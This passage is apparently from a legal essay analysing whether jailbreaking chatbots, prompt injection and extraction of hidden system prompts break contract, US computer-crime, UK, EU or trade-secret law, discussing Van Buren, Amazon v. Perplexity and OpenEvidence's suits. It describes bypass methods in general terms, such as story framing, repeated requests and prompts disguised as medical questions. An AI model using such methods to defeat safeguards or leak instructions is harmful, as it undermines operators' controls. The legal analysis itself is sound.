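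OpenAI's latest policy makes that distinction harder to draw. Its ban on training substitute models now also covers using OpenAI's models to score, rank or select another model's training data. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents this as a clarification of existing restrictions. The policy justifies the ban as a safety measure because training on OpenAI's outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. That risk is real, but the clause also protects OpenAI from competitors, and a court might have to decide which purpose counts.

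### Access to a running service

A company that runs a model on its own servers has a good reply to much of this argument. Copyright law limits copying, but it gives nobody a right to use someone else's computers. A promise not to bypass safeguards limits how a customer may use the service, and a customer can break it without copying any of the model's output.

Henderson and Lemley concede that OpenAI can refuse anyone access to ChatGPT, and they doubt that AI companies sell much beyond access to computing power. But they object that a right to refuse access doesn't justify every condition for granting it. That objection is convincing for a condition such as "do not compete with us", but much less so for one that protects the service itself. They also expect that terms may survive if they are specific and far removed from copying. A ban on bypassing safeguards is certainly far removed from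 copying, but it is less clear whether "circumventing our safeguards" is specific enough, especially for a user who only rephrased a question.

Terms are harder to enforce when people run a model on their own computers. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, whose weights anyone can download, forbids users to circumvent its safety measures, but Meta provides no continuing service that it could withdraw from those who do. People regularly upload copies of such models with the licence altered or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may never have agreed to Meta's terms.

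Even a company with a good claim may hesitate to sue. Its terms can be useful without a lawsuit, because they deter cautious business customers from breaking them and give the company something to cite in its defence if a user's jailbreak harms someone else. Suing also carries a particular risk for AI developers, because they train their models on text from websites whose terms increasingly forbid this. If OpenAI persuaded a court to enforce its terms strictly against a user, website owners could cite the ruling against OpenAI.

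## Is a jailbreak computer hacking?

In February 2024 OpenAI told a federal court in New York that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT, meaning that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts in breach of OpenAI's terms of use. OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss a copyright suit, not suing under a hacking law, so the court did not have to decide whether the word was accurate. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) cites the filing as evidence that AI companies may treat a carefully written prompt as hacking. If the companies were right in law, a user who jailbreaks a chatbot could face prosecution as well as the loss of an account.

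### What the CFAA forbids

Section 1030(a)(2) is the part of the CFAA that best fits a jailbreak. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a Ninth Circuit ruling about an AI shopping assistant, Judge Milan Smith lists what a company suing under that section must show. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access, and thereby obtained information from a "protected computer". The company must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year.

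Almost any computer connected to the internet is a protected computer, so a commercial chatbot qualifies. A person exceeds authorized access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information "in the computer" that they are not entitled to obtain or alter.

Most civil suits require the $5,000 loss, but prosecutors can charge the basic offence, a misdemeanor, without it. The offence becomes a felony if, for example, the information is worth more than $5,000 or the person acted for financial gain. A company can count the reasonable cost of responding to an offence as loss, and forty hours of an engineer's time at $125 an hour would reach $5,000. But in 2021 the Supreme Court linked loss to technological harm, such as corrupted files. The Ninth Circuit left the scope of the loss rule open in the Amazon case, so it is unclear whether time spent studying a jailbreak would count.

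Section 1030(a)(5)(A) makes damaging a computer a separate offence. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and by doing so intentionally causes damage without authorization. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A user with a valid login can commit this offence, for instance by deliberately sending so many requests that a chatbot stops working for everyone else.

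### Gates that are up or down

Congress never defined "authorization". *Norms of Computer Trespass* (Kerr, 2016) quotes a federal appeals court that found the word's meaning "elusive". The paper also describes seven cases in which guilt depended on the word's disputed meaning. Judges disagreed for years about whether someone with a valid login committed a crime by using it for a forbidden purpose.

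The Supreme Court took up that question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had looked up a record in a police database to sell it, and the buyer was part of an FBI sting. The officer was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded authorized access. Justice Amy Coney Barrett described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may or may not enter a computer or a particular area of it, such as a file, folder or database. A person who may enter does not violate this part of the CFAA by doing so for a bad reason.

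The Court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract or policy can too. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* therefore describes the ruling as not fully resolving the lower courts' disagreement.

The Ninth Circuit case *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* shows what can count as a gate. A data company collected public LinkedIn profiles against LinkedIn's wishes, and the court held in 2019 that this probably did not violate the CFAA because no password protected the profiles. Sacharoff, in the *William & Mary Law Review*, treats the decision as a partial adoption of a code-based test, under which access is unauthorized only if someone gets around a technical barrier. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in 2022, after *Van Buren*. LinkedIn later won on its contract claim.

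In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result. Power ran a site that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page, and as part of a promotion it caused messages to go out through its users' Facebook accounts. The users had agreed to this, but Power continued after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The court held Power liable for what it did after the letter, because its users' permission could not replace Facebook's.

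### A pupil with a valid login

The pupil who used a story to get round the homework tutor's refusal intentionally accessed the operator's computer. But the operator had given the pupil an account and invited questions. Much like the police officer, the pupil was allowed to access the system but used it in a forbidden way. If the tutor is open to anyone without an account, *hiQ* makes a hacking claim even harder.

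*Power Ventures* would matter if the operator had banned the pupil, told them to stay away and then caught them returning under a new name. The pupil might then lack authorization altogether, even if every question was innocent. Someone who logs in with a stolen key has the same problem. Someone who uses forged documents to reach a less restricted model that is open only to verified organizations has bypassed a gate in the ordinary sense.

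A jailbreak in the user's own account involves none of these. To treat it as hacking, a prosecutor would have to show that the model's refusal was a gate and that the text the model then wrote was behind that gate.

### Kilovaty's case for liability

In *Hacking Generative AI*, Kilovaty (2025) makes the fullest argument that a jailbreak is computer hacking. He argues that a jailbreak makes a model disregard its "hard-coded" restrictions, which lets the user reach parts of the system that the developer never authorized. That would be the crime of exceeding authorized access.

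In his 2024 article, Kilovaty first treats safeguards as gates made of code. He reads *Van Buren* as making authorization depend on whether a technological gate keeps someone out of part of a computer. Since the code behind a chatbot separates permitted from forbidden content, he reasons that anyone who knowingly gets around it lacks authorization.

The Court did not go this far in *Van Buren*, because it left open what kind of barrier counts. The description of the technology is also doubtful. Refusal training changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens but does not close off any part of the system. A filter looks more like a gate, since it is a separate program that can end the exchange. But a filter checks the content of each message, whereas the gates in *Van Buren* determine who may enter an area. The pupil sent both the refused request and the successful one through the same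 text box to the same model, and was allowed to use that model both times.

In a similar case, federal prosecutors in Nevada charged two men with hacking for using a sequence of button presses that made video poker machines overpay. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing the hacking charge, and prosecutors dropped it in 2013. The manufacturer had not intended the machines to overpay, but the men had only pressed buttons that any player could press. The Tech Policy Lab's *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* makes the same distinction for AI between hacking, which has traditionally meant breaking in past a security protocol, and making a system do something odd, which is not necessarily a break-in.

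Kilovaty's second step is to treat generated text as "information" obtained from a computer. He thinks it makes little difference whether a database already held the information or a model produced it. He is probably right about the meaning of "information", because courts interpret the word broadly. Albert and colleagues point out that looking at data on a screen is likely to count as obtaining it.

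The rest of the definition is harder to meet. Under *Van Buren*, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information located in particular areas of the computer that are off limits. The tutor's answer was not located anywhere before the model wrote it. Every permitted answer also draws on the model's weights, so the weights are hard to treat as an off-limits area, even if they contained the knowledge needed to write this one. Kilovaty's argument is stronger when a user gets a model to reproduce private text from its training data or fetch another customer's records, because that information already existed and the operator had a reason to keep it from the user.

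The same difference weakens Kilovaty's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection. Kerr calls SQL injection "unauthorized and illegal", and Kilovaty concludes that prompt injection should be treated the same way because both make a system do something its code normally restricts. But SQL injection is usually a crime because of the records it gives access to. The comparison is good if a customer tricks a bank's chatbot into revealing a stranger's account details. It is much less persuasive when the pupil gets a worked answer, because no one else's records are involved.

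### Barriers and speed bumps

Kilovaty himself acknowledges a further objection, which is that Kerr's distinction between code that is a real barrier and code that is only a "speed bump" is difficult to apply to generative AI. In Kerr's view, a speed bump slows people down without denying them permission. He gives CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to hold up automated visitors, as an example.

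It is harder to treat a model's refusal as a closed gate because the model's responses are probabilistic. A pupil can get the solution out of the homework tutor just by repeating the same request often enough. If the tutor gives the solution on the 70th request, it would be strange to say that the pupil broke through a gate that had stopped 69 identical requests. A password check, by contrast, gives the same result each time for the same input, and someone who guesses the password has still used another person's credential.

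Filters vary too much in strength for one answer to cover them all. Anthropic's classifiers have withstood skilled attackers for many hours, while a user can sometimes get around a mild restriction by rephrasing a question. If strength were the test, a court might count the classifiers as a barrier but not the mild restriction. But the court would need evidence of how hard each safeguard was to defeat at the time, and users could not know beforehand which refusals it would be a crime to bypass.

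Kilovaty suggests that the law may need to base authorization more on the user's state of mind and on what the model produced. Whether the output was malicious code or sexual images of children would then matter more than the quality of the barrier. That might be sensible, but it is not current law. As he acknowledges, the felony threshold in the CFAA depends on the information's value, not on how dangerous it is. A bomb recipe from a public library, for example, might have very little dollar value.

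The user's intent is easier to prove in some cases than in others. Kilovaty gives the example of an optimized suffix, which is hard to explain as an accident. But people also get past refusals by explaining why they are asking. Even when a user plainly meant to get an answer, a prosecutor must still show that the access was unauthorized.

Finally, the rule of lenity requires courts to resolve genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It also applies in civil suits under the CFAA, because the statute's words must have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. Kilovaty responds to the worry about overreach by proposing to prosecute only a limited set of harmful jailbreaks. Lenity makes that a weak response, because if it is ambiguous whether the statute covers even those jailbreaks, prosecuting selectively doesn't remove the ambiguity.

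### How the answer changes with the attack

Albert and colleagues use "prompt injection" to cover jailbreaks as well, and examine what each kind of attack does. They conclude that there is a reasonable case for liability, even for researchers acting in good faith, but they are more hesitant in their detailed analysis, which the table summarizes.

| Attack | Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Causing damage, (a)(5)(A) |
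|---|---|---|
| A user gets the model to produce or reveal something | Liable if the user had no access at all; unclear if the user had a valid login | Unlikely |
| A user disrupts or degrades the system | Unclear, and only if the user also obtains information | Likely if it affects other users |
| An outsider's planted text extracts information | Less likely, because the victim does the accessing | Unlikely |
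| An outsider's planted text disrupts or degrades the system | Possible, but on an untested theory | Possible, but intent is disputed |

For a user with a valid login, the answer depends on what counts as an "area" of a language model. Albert and colleagues find two readings in *Van Buren*. Some passages suggest that a person has to enter another part of the computer. On that reading, prompting a model is like standing outside a closed door and tricking someone inside into telling a secret, which may be wrongful but isn't entry. Other passages require only that the person obtain information from an area that was off limits. Prompting a model to reveal private training data could then be enough, even though the user never left the text box.

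The second reading is better for prosecutors, but it still requires an area where the information was kept. A system prompt or a private document might satisfy that requirement, which matters for OpenEvidence's claim of unauthorized access against Doximity. It is hard to identify an off-limits area on either reading when the model has just written the answer.

The damage offence avoids the problem of areas, but a jailbreak may not count as damage. Courts generally hold that revealing confidential information does not damage a computer, because the data remain intact and available. Disrupting a system can count. In *Pulte Homes*, the Sixth Circuit accepted that a union's campaign of calls and emails could be damage because it hampered a company's ability to use its phone and email systems. An ordinary jailbreak changes one conversation and leaves the service working for everyone else. Albert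 and colleagues would take a different view of an attack that corrupted other people's answers or took the service down even briefly.

Two related offences, in (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C), apply only to people who had no authorization to begin with, so they do not cover a user with a valid login. Albert and colleagues also suggest that the cost of responding to an attack could be enough for liability under (a)(5)(C), but that provision requires both damage and loss.

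They also raise a free speech defence. A prompt is usually a sentence in English, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech. The closest precedent they found is a 2008 case in which the Massachusetts transit authority tried to stop students from giving a conference talk on how to ride the Boston subway free. The authority argued that the talk would transmit information that could damage a computer. At a hearing, the judge thought "information" probably had a narrower, technical meaning when listed with "program", "code" and "command", but the court never issued a full opinion on the point. A prompt also differs from a lecture because it goes straight to a computer to make it do something. Courts have given software less protection for what it does than for what it expresses, and they could treat prompts the same way.

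### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied the CFAA to an AI product in a case that did not involve a jailbreak. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products into its store. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and bar them from the parts of the site that need a login. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself, so that Amazon could not distinguish it from a human shopper. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity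 fights back*, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter on 31 October 2025 accusing it of hacking, and sued four days later.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems while the case was pending. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the CFAA and its California equivalent. Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Chesney also accepted that Amazon had spent well over $5,000, including the cost of employees' time working on tools to detect and block Comet. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)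 reported.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether AI agents acting for users can lawfully access online platforms. Chesney had concentrated on authorization, but the appeals court decided the case on a question that comes before authorization, namely who had accessed Amazon's computers (Mondaq, *Web Scraping Digest*).

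Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. It said its own computers never contacted Amazon's, because Amazon sent each page to the customer's machine, which then sent the screenshots to Perplexity. Amazon replied that the Assistant acted autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's.

Smith, writing for the court, began with the statute's opening word, "whoever", which refers to a person or an organization, so the Assistant, as a tool, could not be the one accessing anything. Following *Van Buren*, Smith took "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one, and asked whether Perplexity had used the tool to enter Amazon's. On the evidence so far, it had not. The customer entered Amazon's site with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not enter it merely by receiving screenshots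 and sending back instructions. *Power Ventures* did not settle the question, because the court there had only assumed that Power accessed Facebook.

The rule of lenity supported this conclusion. Smith thought Amazon's interpretation would take the CFAA far from its purpose of preventing break-ins. It could also make ordinary customers criminals, as conspirators or accomplices, for letting an assistant shop for them. The court doubted that Congress had intended that. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, and the court found Amazon's evidence of harm to its business weak.

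The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence then available. It left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers, and it did not consider other kinds of claim, such as torts. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

### What happened after the ruling

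On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona (2026). Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) reports that Amazon argued the panel had applied the wrong standard of review, and that the ruling might "occupy the field" because the area has so little case law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity, and the August ruling stayed in place.

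Amazon then rewrote its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what was on its own servers. If Amazon can prove that, it may have the kind of different record that the court said its decision did not cover.

Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Surviving a motion to dismiss means only that Amazon could win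 on those claims if its allegations turn out to be true.

### What the case means for users

Perplexity won the appeal because its customers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon. A jailbreaker cannot use that argument, because someone who types a prompt into ChatGPT is plainly accessing OpenAI's computers. The dispute would be about authorization, which the Ninth Circuit did not decide.

The court's reasons help a jailbreaker more than its holding does. The court required entry into a system or part of one, which fits the first of Albert and colleagues' two readings, under which deception without entry is not enough. It was also reluctant to make a common use of new software a federal crime, and rephrasing a question after a chatbot refuses is at least as common as letting an AI agent shop. Other federal appeals courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but its territory includes California,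 where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

The ruling shifts legal risk toward people who use shopping agents. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA or other claims against Perplexity's users. The court's remarks about lenity make a CFAA claim against an ordinary shopper look weak, but the footnote leaves a contract claim available. Goldman worries that websites will add more contractual barriers, and that people will incur liability because they did not check the terms of each site.

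IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that acting against users may be more legally appropriate, because a person who sends an agent is generally responsible for what it does. Amazon seems to have tried this by suspending customers' accounts, but it reversed course. IAPP also cites *Ryanair v. Booking Holdings*, in which a court allowed a CFAA claim against a company accused of directing someone else's unauthorized access. A company in Perplexity's position could face a similar claim if the access itself were unlawful.

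State law may also cover conduct that the CFAA does not. California's statute defines "access" to include causing a computer to process data, which every prompt does. The Ninth Circuit has held that some offences under the statute do not require unauthorized access, only that a person knowingly accessed a computer and then took or used data without permission. Those offences could support a claim over private data that a model revealed. It is less clear that a user "takes" data when a model writes something new for them.

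### Britain's wider offence

British law has no equivalent of the gates test. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the person got past a security measure, obtained anything valuable or caused a loss.

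Section 17 defines the terms broadly. A person secures access to a program by using it, and to data by having a computer display it. Access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and lacks consent from someone who is. Someone who prompts a chatbot is using a program and making a computer perform a function. A British prosecutor could therefore argue that the operator consented to ordinary use of the model but not to use that defeats its safeguards.

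The courts have accepted that consent can be limited. In *Allison* (1999), an American Express employee was allowed to view the accounts assigned to her but looked at others. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that permission to see some data did not extend to other data of the same kind. That helps a prosecutor if a jailbroken assistant reveals a stranger's file. It helps less with the homework tutor, where the pupil was entitled to use the program and no separate data were off limits. In *Bignell* (1997), a lower court acquitted two police officers who had obtained records from the police computer for private purposes, much as the US Supreme Court later ruled for the officer in *Van Buren*. The Lords in *Allison* criticized some of the reasoning in *Bignell*, so *Bignell* is not a reliable defence.

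The user must also know that the access is unauthorized. This is easier to prove when the terms expressly forbid bypassing safeguards and the user has read them and used an elaborate jailbreak. The terms are much weaker evidence against someone who only reworded a question.

Section 3 carries up to ten years in prison. It applies to a person who knowingly does an unauthorized act in relation to a computer, and who intends to impair the operation of a computer or program or is reckless about doing so. In *DPP v. Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email did not cover bulk email intended to disrupt its system. The comparison is imperfect, because a jailbreaker sends one message that the service is designed to receive. Still, section 3 covers temporary impairment, and a prosecutor could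 argue that a user who makes a safety filter fail has impaired that program for the length of a conversation. The defence would answer that the filter ran as built but reached the wrong result.

### Is a safeguard a "security measure" in EU law?

The European Union's offence is closer to the American one. Article 3 of Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, requires member states to criminalise intentional access "without right" to all or part of an information system when the person gains access "by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. States can go further in their own laws.

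The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, state that a breach of terms of service should not lead to criminal liability when the breach would be the only reason for treating the access as unauthorized. An AI company's ban on jailbreaking is therefore not enough by itself for criminal liability under the directive, and a prosecutor would have to rely on the safeguard.

The directive does not define "security measure". Article 3 is about access, so the measure presumably has to protect the system, or part of it, from people who have no right to access it. A login does this, and so does an identity check that controls entry to a less restricted model. A filter that blocks instructions for making weapons is a security measure in the everyday sense, since companies build such filters to keep the public safe. But output filters and refusal training limit what the system will write for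 someone who already has access. A jailbreak may infringe such a measure without giving the user access to any further part of the system.

Both sides can cite the EU's AI Act of 2024. One of its recitals lists the circumvention of safety measures among the threats that cybersecurity for the most powerful models should take into account, which supports treating safeguards as security. But the same list mentions unauthorized access separately, which suggests that the legislators considered the two different.

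The wording of a national law can matter more than the wording of the directive. Section 202a of Germany's criminal code makes it an offence to overcome protection to reach data that are specially secured against unauthorized access and not intended for the person reaching them. A customer file that an assistant was supposed to keep private could meet that description, but a homework answer is a poor fit because the model wrote it for the pupil who asked.

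## Is it lawful to extract an AI product's hidden instructions?

The homework tutor's system prompt exists before the user types anything, unlike its answer, which the model writes in response. Somebody at the operator wrote the prompt, perhaps over months of testing, and meant to keep it from users. The operator therefore has two possible claims against someone who extracts it, neither of which fits an ordinary jailbreak well. One is under trade-secret law, and the other is under Section 1201, the part of United States copyright law that forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

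No American court has decided whether extracting a system prompt is unlawful in itself. OpenEvidence, the medical information company, brought three suits in 2025 that might have led to a decision, and all three ended without one.

### OpenEvidence against its competitors

| Defendant | Federal court | Filed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical and a co-founder | Massachusetts, No. 1:25-cv-10471 | 26 February 2025 | OpenEvidence withdrew it in October 2025 |
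| Doximity | Massachusetts, No. 1:25-cv-11802 | 20 June 2025 | Settlement in October 2026 |
| Veracity Health | Northern California | June 2025 | Settlement, reported to the court on 31 October 2025 |

In all three suits, OpenEvidence objected to the use of false medical credentials as well as to the prompts, so even a win might have settled little about users who log in honestly.

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) sets out the allegations against Pathway. Anyone could ask OpenEvidence's chatbot two questions a week. Healthcare providers could get unlimited use of a stronger model by registering with their National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number that the US government assigns to them. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, who lives in Canada, registered in September 2024 with the number of a medical professional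 in Florida, and that in November he entered dozens of prompts meant to extract the system prompt. Some were open requests for it, and others mixed the request into a question about a drug or a disease. OpenEvidence sent a letter on 19 December demanding that Pathway stop, and alleged that Pathway used the service again afterwards.

OpenEvidence sued Pathway for misappropriation of trade secrets, computer fraud, breach of contract, circumvention under Section 1201 and unfair competition. It alleged that Pathway had obtained some or all of the system prompt and used it to improve a competing product, but only "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for what they suspect but can't yet show.

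In June 2025 Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes the episode as a single 15-minute chat on a public service, in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. The co-founder was a licensed physician in Canada, where doctors don't have the American number, and he had signed up under his real name. Pathway also accused OpenEvidence's staff of using false numbers to try out Pathway's product.

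Pathway pointed out that OpenEvidence had quoted the prompts but left out the chatbot's answers. This is a serious gap, because an operator can normally log both sides of a conversation. If the chatbot had revealed its system prompt in that chat, OpenEvidence should have been able to produce the answer. OpenEvidence's best reply was that Pathway might have used other accounts, under false names, that OpenEvidence had not yet traced.

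The case ended for commercial reasons after Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence then withdrew the suit without prejudice, which left it free to bring the claims again, and planned to pursue the allegations in another of its suits.

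Less is known about the Veracity case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) describes it as a suit over breaking the terms of service to access the product and obtain information from it. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health*, a vendor's blog post, says OpenEvidence alleged more than 600 attempts to get in by impersonating healthcare professionals, but no court tested that figure.

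### The Doximity ruling and settlement

OpenEvidence accused Doximity's executives of impersonating physicians and extracting trade secrets over several months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Says Competitor Hacked Prompts to Steal Secrets*. The alleged prompts included questions about which model the product used and what rules it followed. These prompts are easy to confuse with those in the Pathway case, partly because Bush and Gray cite Pathway's docket number for Doximity's filings. The queries Bush and Gray quote do not appear in the Pathway complaint.

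Doximity moved to dismiss the trade-secret claim by citing OpenEvidence's own complaint, which alleged that "any member of the public could easily" get the same information by asking the chatbot. Doximity argued that such information can't be secret. OpenEvidence then amended its complaint and dropped the claim. Dropping it isn't a ruling that the claim was bad, but it suggests the claim was awkward to plead. OpenEvidence had reason to stress how easily an attacker could get the information, since that showed its product needed legal protection, but it also had to argue that the information was hard to get in order to show that it was secret.

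The remaining claims included computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, the claim that Doximity had unfairly profited at OpenEvidence's expense. Doximity countersued for defamation and false advertising. *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, dates the court's only substantial ruling to January 2026, when Judge Richard Stearns allowed both sides' claims to go forward.

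That ruling only refused to dismiss the claims, so it doesn't establish that prompt extraction is computer hacking. 何 reports the result without the judge's reasons, and OpenEvidence had alleged both that Doximity's people got in with other people's credentials and that they then entered manipulative prompts. Using those credentials could by itself make the access unauthorized under the CFAA, so the outcome doesn't show that the prompts would have been enough without them.

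The parties paused the case for mediation, then resumed their dispute over evidence. *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (Manganis, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the court on 15 October 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle. At the time, according to 何, OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over important internal messages. The next day, the parties asked the court to dismiss all claims and counterclaims permanently. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) also reports the settlement. No OpenEvidence suit from 2025 remains in which a court could rule on prompt extraction.

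### Can a system prompt be a trade secret?

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects business and technical information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also prove that someone misappropriated the secret, either by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, or by disclosing or using it without consent after getting it improperly.

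A company that sues must also describe its secret clearly enough for a court to distinguish it from ordinary knowledge. Pathway objected that OpenEvidence had called its system prompt a "brain", a "blueprint" and a "crown jewel" but never explained what was in it, even in a sealed filing. The objection seems fair, because a court can't use those metaphors to judge whether the prompt is valuable or already known.

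Some system prompts would fail the value test. If the homework tutor's prompt only tells the model to be friendly and not to give the final answer, a rival could write its own version in a minute. A prompt that specifies which hint to give after each kind of mistake, and has been refined over thousands of lessons, could save the rival a lot of work. OpenEvidence said its own prompt was of this second kind, the product of years of experiment. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), the law professor James Grimmelmann called system prompts "a really thin layer of instructions" for customizing an existing model, and thought the claims about damage exaggerated. Anthropic publishes many of its system prompts, so at least one large developer sees little harm in competitors reading them.

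OpenEvidence's lead counsel, Stephen Broome, argued that the case needed no new law. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI Trade Secrets* quotes him as saying that trade-secret law and the CFAA plainly protect "underlying computer code". But a system prompt usually consists of ordinary sentences, not software, even though OpenEvidence often calls it "system prompt code". Trade-secret law can still protect those sentences if they are secret and valuable, as it does recipes and customer lists.

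To show that it had protected its system prompt, OpenEvidence listed confidentiality agreements, encryption, bans on suspicious accounts, a prohibition in its terms, and training the model not to reveal its instructions. Only a few employees could see the prompt. The law requires reasonable measures, and no available training or filter would stop every attempt, so it would be harsh to deny legal protection just because one attempt worked. Eric Goldman expects a court to find eventually that a developer did enough, even though someone clever can still get around its defences.

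But an operator can also keep its most valuable material out of the context window, in ordinary software that the model can't quote. The tutor's program, for example, could choose the right hint itself and pass only that hint to the model. A court might reasonably ask why an operator gave its most valuable text to a model that talks to the public.

### What a public chatbot will tell anyone

The strongest argument against trade-secret protection is that if a chatbot reveals its instructions to anyone who asks, anyone can readily find them out. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers quoted by Bloomberg Law, thinks a company that releases its AI to the public can't avoid this problem with a clause against reverse engineering. The information would still be easy to get, so she doesn't think it should count as a trade secret.

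Some technical evidence supports this view. Zhang and Ippolito recovered most system prompts in some of their tests with a few fixed queries, and a text that a stock question can reveal is hard to call secret. But results vary between products, and courts look at whether people could actually obtain the information readily. Bush and Gray cite a 2021 appeals ruling, *Mallet v. Lacayo*, for the point that a theoretical possibility of reverse engineering is no defence. If Pathway's account is right, 15 minutes of determined questioning failed to extract the prompt from OpenEvidence's chatbot. That would support OpenEvidence's claim that the prompt was secret but undermine its claim that Pathway took anything.

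Public access to OpenEvidence's chatbot was also limited. Visitors without an account could ask only two questions a week, so entering two dozen prompts would have taken twelve weeks. Registered users also had a different model, and it isn't clear that the free version would have revealed the same instructions. Pathway replied that the content its staff saw was available without a login by the time of the dispute. A court would have had to compare the two versions to decide who was right.

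### Improper means or reverse engineering

The statute protects even a genuine secret only against improper means. Its examples are theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy, persuading someone else to breach one, and espionage "through electronic or other means". It expressly allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made.

False credentials are the easier case, because entering another person's medical number is a misrepresentation to the company that checks it. In *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that a competitor had used improper means when it obtained software by deception and then studied it. The court rejected the competitor's defense that this was reverse engineering, because the competitor had not obtained the software honestly.

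Lawyers disagree about whether a user who logs in honestly may extract the hidden instructions. Bush and Gray think the weight of authority favours treating prompt injection as misappropriation. They argue that someone who reverse engineers a product works backward from it through their own effort, while a prompt injection deceives the system into revealing what its designers meant it to withhold. Grimmelmann instead calls prompt extraction a widely practised form of reverse engineering, and even a competitive sport.

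Bush and Gray's comparison is weakest when the user simply asks for the system prompt, because a plain request contains no false statement. A request disguised as a medical question is more devious, but it misleads only a program, and a program has no duty of secrecy that a user could persuade it to breach. The remaining grounds are "espionage" and the courts' general sense of fair dealing, for which Bush and Gray rely mainly on two cases.

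In *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), someone hired photographers to fly over a chemical plant under construction, where parts of a secret process were visible because the roof had not yet been built. The flight broke no law, but the Fifth Circuit held that the photographers' conduct could still be improper. The court reasoned that a company should not have to defend itself against every devious method when no reasonable defence is available, and that roofing over a building site would have been an unreasonable burden.

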